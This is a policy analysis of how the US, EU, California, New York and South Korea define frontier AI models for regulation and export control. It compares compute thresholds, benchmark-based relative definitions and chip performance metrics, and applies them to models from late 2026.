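The order's definition gave help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control as examples, which were three of the white paper's four dangers, but omitted disinformation. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. Paul Scharre explained in notes on the order for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, that people can remove such safeguards with a few hundred dollars' worth of further training.

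Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president call on industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies developing these models or showing an intent to do so. The reports had to describe the companies' training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. This gave the government information about training runs still in progress.

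Nobody could apply the fourth condition to a model still in training, so the order also directed Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim ones. The main interim condition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Such a biology model might not have met the order's own definition, which required broad data and a wide range of uses. In practice, whether a developer had to report depended on these thresholds, and the definition's wording about danger gave the reason for the requirement.

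Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs often run at less than half the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The government could therefore learn about clusters big enough to train a reportable model before anyone trained one.

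The lower threshold for biological models shows that officials can set a compute threshold for a narrow field when they have a specific danger in mind. They set none for image recognition, and the drone's model would have been too small and too narrow for the order to cover anyway.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as he later reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). No developer had by then published figures that put a model over 10^26, so the public record gives little evidence of how well the threshold worked. The figure remained in use, briefly in an export rule Commerce had issued a few days before the revocation, and for longer in state law.

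### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest requirements for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Providers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* quotes the act's definition of that phrase, which covers capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This relative definition is nearly the same as the British wording from 2023. As a shortcut, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total (European Commission, *Article 51*).

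A company whose model exceeds the compute threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the data and the compute, and the European Commission adds the number of users and access to tools in a set of questions and answers. The EU combines three of the four basic methods: a compute threshold, a relative definition and designation.

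Claude Fable 5.2 would meet the relative definition regardless of its training compute because it led a major ranking. Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it scored twelve points behind the leader in late October, so Moonshot would have a basis for contesting its classification. Its open weights wouldn't help, because the act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements only if they don't pose a systemic risk.

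According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Kimi K3.1 Pro took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a customer who downloaded it could modify it using nearly 10^25 FLOP, almost the EU threshold, without becoming a provider.

The Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for counting as a general-purpose model. The model must also be able to generate language, images or video. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a model with about a billion parameters and a substantial dataset as typical. By the formula, that model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The drone's model doesn't qualify because it doesn't generate language, images or video.

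A system built only for an army would probably fall outside the whole EU AI Act, however capable it is. Article 2, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems put into use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Anthropic couldn't take Claude Fable 5.2 out of the act by selling it to a defence ministry, because it sells the same model to everyone else. The boundary is less clear for police and border forces, and an article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, describes the difficulty of separating national security from public security.

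The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the compute threshold as "initial" and subject to change with algorithms and hardware, and the Commission can change it without a new act of Parliament. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Lawmakers amended other parts of the act that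 summer, but the consolidated text of 27 July kept the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

### California, New York and South Korea

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer adds to an earlier model. Moonshot would therefore have to count the training of Kimi K3 toward the total for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

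The law addresses danger in developers' duties, through the term "catastrophic risk", rather than in this definition. The enacted text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines the term as a "foreseeable and material risk", arising from the developer's work, of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the compute threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic supported the bill, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, while several technology trade groups opposed it.

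New York's original definition was more elaborate. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the Act combined this threshold with spending on training. A separate clause covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

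Hochul signed the bill but objected that it put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law close to California's. New York now defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, regardless of what they spend on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the deadlines for disclosing safety incidents still differ, at 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

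South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires operators of AI systems above a training-compute threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is set by decree, so the government can change it without going back to the National Assembly. The act exempts AI that serves only national defence or security.

| Law | Line in FLOP | Who has the main duties | Start |
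|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Providers of models with systemic risk | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | Operators of systems above the line | January 2026 |

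In December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If those challenges succeed, the United States will have no general law that uses a compute threshold for frontier models.

### Whether the number still picks out the right models

The oldest objection to compute thresholds is that algorithms improve. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. If that rate has held, a model that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in late 2026, and a developer could match it while staying far below the American threshold. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this and suggested a threshold that would fall automatically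 as models improved on standard tests.

In Europe, by contrast, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Developers had been spending more on training every year, and by April 2026 Bertuzzi was reporting that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months, so a category meant for the most advanced models was coming to include many ordinary ones.

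Both sides can be right, because they want the compute threshold to serve different purposes, and a single figure can't serve both. A threshold meant to catch models that could help someone make a weapon should fall over time, since training a model with that ability takes less and less compute. A threshold meant to catch the few leading models should rise with spending. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities points to the second purpose, but much of the argument for regulating these models in 2023 concerned the first.

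Distillation worsens the problem at the lower end. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed it, along with efficiency and reinforcement learning, among the developments undermining compute thresholds. Qwen 3.8 27B, the small Chinese model that scored within a point of far larger ones in August 2026, would have needed about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, four times as many as Llama 3.1 used. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this is only a small part of the compute behind a distilled model. A teacher model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^23 operations to generate a trillion tokens, or 4 percent of the EU threshold. The far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. New York's original clause on distilled models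 addressed this gap, but California has no such clause.

A training compute threshold also doesn't reflect what a model does after training. Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on the Artificial Analysis index at its highest effort setting, with the same weights and training compute. The UK government noted in 2023 that better prompts, tools and surrounding software could cheaply raise a model's abilities. Two customers with the same model can therefore have quite different capabilities, but the law treats them alike. This weakness seems more serious now than in 2023, when most models answered immediately.

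Outsiders also can't check the compute totals of leading American developers, which have mostly stopped publishing parameter and token counts. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU, proposed comparing two independent estimates, one from parameters and data and one from hardware. Meta published the figures needed for both estimates of Llama 3.1. Training used nearly 31 million hours of chip time, at about 4 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip, which comes to about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. That is a sixth more than the estimate from parameters and data. The difference doesn't change which side of either threshold Llama 3.1 falls on, but it would matter for a model close to one. The study also discussed whistleblower protection and monitoring of large clusters, since comparing estimates doesn't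 help with undeclared training runs.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Their main reply is that developers know before training starts roughly how much compute a model will take, because they reserve chips months in advance. This is why the AI Act can require a company to notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). The reply is convincing for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. It is much weaker for duties that begin at release, because by then the developer can test the finished model.

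The other reply is that the threshold only has to work as a first filter, which spares small developers and helps regulators decide which models to examine more closely. The strength of this reply depends on how the law handles models that the threshold misclassifies. Under the AI Act, a company can contest a model's inclusion, and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold missed, though it first has to learn that the model exists and is dangerous. Erben and colleagues also recommended regular reviews of the threshold. California has no procedure for covering a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Its Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

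## The benchmark definition in the US national security memorandum of October 2024

Executive Order 14110 called for a memorandum on AI in national security, and President Biden signed it a year later, on 24 October 2024, as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). The memorandum, titled *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave national security agencies a definition of a "frontier AI model" as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance". The definition has no numerical threshold. Officials were to judge performance by "widely accepted publicly available benchmarks" or by "similar assessments of reasoning, science, and overall capabilities".

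This definition is relative and does not depend on danger or training compute. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the memorandum mostly ignored the AI of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition, and concentrated on models like those behind ChatGPT.

### The clause, word by word

The term "general-purpose" excludes the drone's model and is the easiest part of the clause to apply. The noun that follows, "system", is harder to apply because Biden defined a frontier model as a kind of system, whereas Executive Order 14110 treated a model as one component and a system as the whole product. Published scores often measure the whole product. For example, Anthropic's Fable models can pass requests that trigger a safety filter to another model, and when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1, the substitutes produced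 about 4 percent of the output. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers of the earlier Claude Fable 5 had to choose between letting the substitute answer and marking the task as failed.

Biden did not specify how close to the cutting edge counts as "near" or how to decide which models set that edge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index in June 2026 with 60 points but was unavailable, and that the best available model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56. An agency measuring from the best available model would have set its cut-off four points lower than one measuring from Claude Fable 5.

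The memorandum's definition refers to "widely accepted" benchmarks, but a test usually needs time to become widely accepted, and by then the best models may have mastered it. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced three widely used tests with less familiar ones because the old tests could no longer distinguish between the leading models, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. An official who insisted on wide acceptance would have kept the old tests.

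It isn't clear whether "publicly available" means that the public must be able to see a benchmark's tasks or only its results. One part of the Intelligence Index consists of 657 office tasks that Artificial Analysis keeps private to make it harder for developers to train on them. If the tasks must be public, that test doesn't qualify. The phrase is also hard to apply to unreleased models. For example, independent testers couldn't evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public.

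The phrase **"similar assessments"** solves several of the problems above because it allows an agency to use private or classified tests. But those tests must still measure "reasoning, science, and overall capabilities". That list omits hacking and knowledge of weapons, the main subjects of the safety tests Biden ordered, so a model that was mediocre overall but excellent at breaking into networks would not have counted as a frontier model.

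Biden also gave the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to develop or recommend benchmarks covering science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. The government was therefore still choosing benchmarks when it adopted a definition that depended on them.

### The duties, and how few of them used the term

The memorandum contains dozens of instructions to agencies. These are the main ones on testing and buying AI, with the deadlines converted to dates:

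| Who | Task | Due | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Seek voluntary tests of at least two models before release | 180 days (22 April 2025) | "Frontier AI models" |
| AI Safety Institute | Report to the president on safety assessments | 270 days (21 July 2025), then yearly | "Frontier AI models" |
| Energy Department | Complete first evaluations of a model's nuclear and radiological knowledge | 180 days (22 April 2025) | "A frontier AI model" |
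| AI Safety Institute | Publish guidance for developers on testing and managing risks | 180 days (22 April 2025) | "Dual-use foundation models" |
| National Security Agency | Build the capacity for rapid classified tests of help with cyberattacks | 120 days (21 February 2025) | "AI models" |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Plan classified tests on chemical and biological threats | 210 days (22 May 2025) | "Advanced AI models" |
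| Defense and intelligence working group | Recommend changes to purchasing rules | 210 days (22 May 2025) | "AI" |

Only the first three tasks depended on the new definition. "Dual-use foundation model" came from the 2023 order, and "advanced" had no definition. The differences in terms may be due to careless drafting, but some were useful. For example, the National Security Agency could test any model that looked dangerous without first establishing that it was near the cutting edge.

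None of these tasks required anything of companies. The institute's tests before release were "subject to private sector cooperation", and it could not compel a developer to take part. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behaviour without human direction, and the ability to build other models with the same skills.

The institute had to know whether a model was at the frontier before the public could use it, but outsiders do most benchmark testing after release. Developers have their own scores, however, and some let outsiders test models before release. For example, Artificial Analysis evaluated both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 before Anthropic released them.

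The memorandum's provisions on theft use another term, "critical technical artifacts", for information that would substantially lower the cost for someone other than the developer to recreate, obtain or use a model's capabilities. This includes the model's weights and sometimes its training data and code. The Biden administration told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider, when reviewing a deal, whether a foreign buyer would gain access to such information about "powerful AI systems".

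The weights of Claude Fable 5.2 are an obvious example. The drone's weights also meet the definition of an artifact, which sets no minimum level of performance, although the committee might not consider the drone's model "powerful". The protection would have come too late for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot has already published the weights.

Biden asked for faster purchasing procedures, easier entry for companies new to government contracts, and more weight on suppliers' technical ability. He also told agencies to make general-purpose systems easier to share and to consider large-scale AI when building computing facilities. According to CSIS, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, worried that the country had the best AI but wasn't using it. But no purchasing instruction required an agency to buy a frontier model or to replace one that had fallen behind.

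### A companion framework that sorted by use

On the same day, the White House published a second document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. It applied to all AI in national security systems and classified uses of AI rather than models. It prohibited some uses, labelled others "high-impact", and put those involving decisions about the government's own staff in a third group. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a copy in a collection of AI policies, has the full lists.

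Claude Fable 5.2 could fall into any of these categories, depending on how an agency used it. An agency that used it to draft supply reports would normally have had no special duties. Relying on it alone to produce finished intelligence analysis was presumed to be high-impact, and letting it make the final decision on someone's asylum status was forbidden. The same rules would have applied to a much weaker model used in these ways.

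High-impact uses required an assessment of risks and benefits, tests in realistic conditions, trained operators and regular monitoring. An agency's chief AI officer could grant renewable waivers of up to a year for any of these requirements. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) reports the American Civil Liberties Union's objection that the agencies were being left to police themselves.

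For AI in weapons, the framework deferred to Directive 3000.09, so an armed drone was subject to the tests for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The framework also prohibited officers from using an unarmed drone's camera and model to check for civilians before a strike, unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff were supervising the estimates. This was one of the stricter rules in the two documents, and it applied to the small model even though that model fell outside every part of the frontier definition.

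The separation also let officials add newly worrying uses without the president's signature because, as CSIS notes, the framework was easier to amend than the memorandum.

### The definition applied to late-2026 scores

The memorandum was no longer in force by the autumn of 2026, but its definition can still be applied to models from that season. The table uses version 5 of the Intelligence Index, with "near" defined first as within ten points of the leader and then as within twenty. For comparison, it includes Claude Fable 5.1, which led the index at the start of September. That model's score of 50 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*.

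| Model | Score | Points behind | Within 10 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 | In | In |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50 | 15 | Out | In |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 | Out | In |
| The drone's model | None | – | Out | Out |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is only just inside the wider limit. Its score and Claude Fable 5.1's are from version 5.0, while the leader's is from version 5.0.1. Artificial Analysis regraded a physics test worth 10 percent of the total for the newer version, and that alone might move a model's score by a point or two. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap to the top closed models at 11 or 12 points. This appears to be the gap in October, before Claude Fable 5.2 came out. On either figure, the model is within a twenty-point limit but not a ten-point one.

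Neither margin is obviously right. A twenty-point margin puts the cut-off at 45, only a little above the median score of 40 among models Artificial Analysis treats as comparable to Claude Fable 5.2, so it is a stretch to call a model at the cut-off "near the cutting-edge". A ten-point margin, however, excludes a model that had set a record eleven weeks earlier.

An agency could instead measure "near" in time, since the definition does not favour points over months. EconoTimes reported that, on a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. A rule that covered models up to six months behind the leaders would probably include it.

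A fixed margin doesn't produce stable results either. At the end of April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was six points behind the leader, GPT-5.5, in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By mid-July its successor, Kimi K3, was within three points of Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). With a five-point limit, Moonshot's best model would have been outside the frontier in April, inside it in July and outside again by the end of October.

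On October 23, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both had 53 points, two fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Willison. Any margin wide enough to include the two American models would also have included the Chinese one. An agency that understood "frontier" to mean a few American suppliers would therefore have had to abandon its own benchmark definition.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A benchmark can't rank models when they all fail, or all pass, nearly every task. On two tests from ARC Prize, an organisation that sets reasoning puzzles for AI, models went most of the way from failing nearly every task to passing nearly every task within the lifetime of a typical procurement programme.

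ARC-AGI-2 asks a model to work out the rule behind a few patterns of coloured squares and apply it to a new one. Chollet and colleagues, who designed the test, reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026.

The next test, ARC-AGI-3, puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments where they have to work out what to do. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 percent. Claude Opus 5 easily led the test that summer, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent.

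The model got that score on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79 percent. An official applying the 2024 definition would have had to choose a setup to determine which model was at the cutting edge of this test, and Biden left that choice open too.

Artificial Analysis has replaced tests in its Intelligence Index at a similar rate. When Biden signed the memorandum, developers commonly reported scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two sets of hard exam questions. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from the index in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, stayed in the index for five months. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from specialists, with a selection of 1,000 questions. It introduced four versions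 of the index in September 2026 alone.

Replacing the tests in an index keeps it useful for comparing current models, but the new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. An agency that wrote a minimum score into a contract would also need to name the version of the index, and might have to pay for testing on a version no one else still used.

### What happened after the 2023 order fell

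Biden wrote only about seven new definitions into NSM-25 and took the rest from section 3 of Executive Order 14110, as Parrish and colleagues noted a month later. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. The memorandum remained in force until June 2026, so it relied on definitions from a revoked order for almost seventeen months.

The order's revocation affected the definition of a frontier model less than most others, because Biden had written that definition into the memorandum itself. It still used the term "AI system", which took its meaning from the revoked order. The definition of "dual-use foundation model", the term used for the institute's guidance, came entirely from that order.

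One reading of such a gap is that the old definitions still applied within the memorandum. Courts often read statutes this way, treating one that borrows a particular provision as keeping the borrowed words even if Congress later repeals the original. The other reading is that the president had withdrawn the definitions and officials should no longer use them. A court was unlikely to settle the matter, since the memorandum gave nobody enforceable rights, and the agencies could choose whichever reading suited them.

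The companion framework had the same weakness. Part of its list of high-impact uses referred to an appendix in a 2024 White House budget office memorandum, which the office replaced in April 2025.

The memorandum's timing probably mattered more than its borrowed wording. Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed it. By then, only the 30-day deadline for setting up a purchasing group and the 45-day deadline for setting up a committee of chief AI officers had passed. The next deadlines were two days away, and every task in the table above came due under Trump, who had just ordered a review of everything done under the 2023 order. The review covered NSM-25 because Biden had issued it to carry out a section of that order.

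Some of the testing went ahead anyway. The AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, although Anthropic had released the Claude model two days before Biden signed the memorandum. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it remained the companies' main point of contact for voluntary testing.

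In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of American models and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks. It used public tests and tests it had built with other agencies and universities, and concluded that DeepSeek's models were behind. This method was close to the one in Biden's definition, which combines public benchmarks with "similar assessments". But officials weren't necessarily following the memorandum, since anyone comparing models would do much the same.

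It is harder to tell whether the agencies met the other deadlines, because they were to send their findings to the president and much of the testing was classified. The revocation ended developers' duty to report their training plans, so for its testing the government depended on companies to volunteer that information as well as access.

### The case for a relative definition, and the case against

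The main argument for a relative definition is that it doesn't go out of date. The memorandum's wording applied to o1 in December 2024 and would have applied to Claude Fable 5.2 two years later without amendment. Over the same period, European officials were still debating whether to change their compute threshold.

Outsiders can also apply the definition to a released model by testing it, even if the developer keeps its training compute secret. A relative definition also covers a distilled model that cost little to make, if it performs like the leading models.

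These are good reasons to use a benchmark definition for buying and for voluntary testing, but they count for less when a company faces a penalty. A developer can't know in advance whether its next model will be near the cutting edge, because this depends on what competitors release in the meantime. A model could become subject to duties because a rival's launch was delayed, then be freed from them when a competitor released a stronger model, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

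Companies can also influence the measurement. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular public ranking, where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one for download. Meta wanted a higher score, but a developer might want a lower one if a high score triggered burdensome duties, and could submit its model at a low effort setting. Private tasks and fixed settings help against both tactics, but they partly conflict with the requirement that benchmarks be "publicly available".

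The most serious objection is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears. If Claude Fable 5.1 could have helped somebody attack a power grid on 1 September 2026, it could still do so in mid-November, when it was fifteen points behind the leader and outside a ten-point margin. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because copies remain in circulation after the model stops counting as frontier.

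A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping every model covered once it has qualified, but the list would grow each year and fill up with models that hardly anyone uses. It could instead test models directly for the dangerous ability. Biden's memorandum already included some direct testing through the National Security Agency's classified cyber tests, which applied to "AI models" regardless of rank.

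## Export controls on models and chips, 2025 to 2026

Less than three months after President Biden signed the October 2024 memorandum, his Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued what is usually called the AI diffusion rule. It set a threshold for frontier models in export law, where a mistake can bring penalties. The law firm Steptoe describes the rule's licence requirement for model weights as the first export control of that kind. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. By the end of 2026, the United States controlled exports of the chips used to make frontier models but had no export control aimed at the models themselves.

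In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS called the frontier "constantly advancing" and equated it with "the largest and most advanced models available at any given time". This is close to how engineers use the term, but the control itself was based on a numerical threshold.

### The control on model weights

BIS added entry 4E091 to its control list, covering the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count included fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing data. BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It didn't set a lower threshold because models trained with less compute were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered them too.

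Sending such weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial for most countries. BIS reasoned that anyone who stole the weights once could copy them forever. Companies based in the United States or in 18 friendly places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could use an exception if they met security conditions. For example, Anthropic could have kept a copy of a covered model in its own data centre in Brazil, but would have needed a licence to give one to a Brazilian company. The control also covered weights that foreign developers produced on chips subject to US rules.

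BIS put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. The control would therefore have affected where Anthropic stored a model like Claude Fable 5.2, but not foreign customers' use of it.

Published weights were exempt however much compute had been used to train them, so the control would not have covered Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations, and it judged that for the time being the benefits of open weights to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. A company could also add up to 2 × 10^25 operations of its own training to a published model and keep the result private without losing the exemption. The developer of a closed model would have needed a licence to send its weights to one trusted customer in Brazil, but not to post them online for everybody.

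BIS also tied the threshold to the best open model. It wanted to release closed models from the control once an open one had overtaken them, because there is little reason to steal a closed model that is weaker than one anyone can download. The legal text did this indirectly, by excluding any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If matching that model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would in effect have risen to that figure.

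But this compares amounts of compute, not the models themselves. If the earlier guess of 3 × 10^25 operations for Kimi K3.1 Pro is right, matching it takes at most that much compute, which is already below 10^26, so the exclusion has no effect. An American company that had spent 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a worse model would still have needed a licence, even though BIS meant to release such models. The provision worked only if open models improved by using more compute, and DeepSeek had shown with V3, a few weeks before the rule came out, that they could improve in other ways.

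### A withdrawal that took eighteen months

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Neither reason was specific to the 10^26 threshold or to model weights.

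The control on model weights remained in the regulations, since a press release cannot repeal it. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule to carry out the change, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, since the government has five years to bring a case.

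BIS deleted entry 4E091 and most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 ten days earlier. If its training took more than 10^26 operations, its weights were subject to a licence requirement for at least those ten days, although the government had said it would not enforce that requirement.

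### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates chips by "total processing performance", or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, in trillions, and the 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers it works with. Chipmakers' published speeds already count both operations, so in practice one can multiply the published speed by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

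989 × 16 = 15,824

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, but the score is nearly the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Multiplying by the bit length keeps a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting speed at another precision. The calculation uses the "dense" speed, not the higher figures chipmakers advertise for data containing many zeros.

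The strictest category, 3A090.a on the control list, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The category also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could avoid the 4,800 threshold by wiring together many small, fast chips.

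The diffusion rule used the same unit for national quotas. Most countries outside the friendly group could each import chips with a combined 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre operators could each install more, up to about 320,000 H100s per country by 2027. BIS set these larger allowances about twelve months, or "one generation", behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The allowances thus defined the frontier in relative terms, measured in chips, and depended on a three-year forecast of cluster growth.

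### What China can buy

For years, BIS reviewed applications to ship advanced chips to China with a presumption of denial. It relaxed this policy in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It added the bandwidth limit because TPP measures only arithmetic. A chip generating text must also repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, which often limits its speed.

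| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Exports from the US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| A drone's chip, at 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 400 | Low | Below the TPP lines |

The limit of 21,000 is less than half a percent above the score of the MI325X. BIS named that chip and the H200 as examples of what it would consider, so it probably chose the products before the number. The older limit of 4,800 is just under the score of the A100, which dates from 2020.

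To get a licence for chips under the limit, the exporter must certify that American customers won't wait longer for their orders and that its shipments to China won't exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users from China and several other countries.

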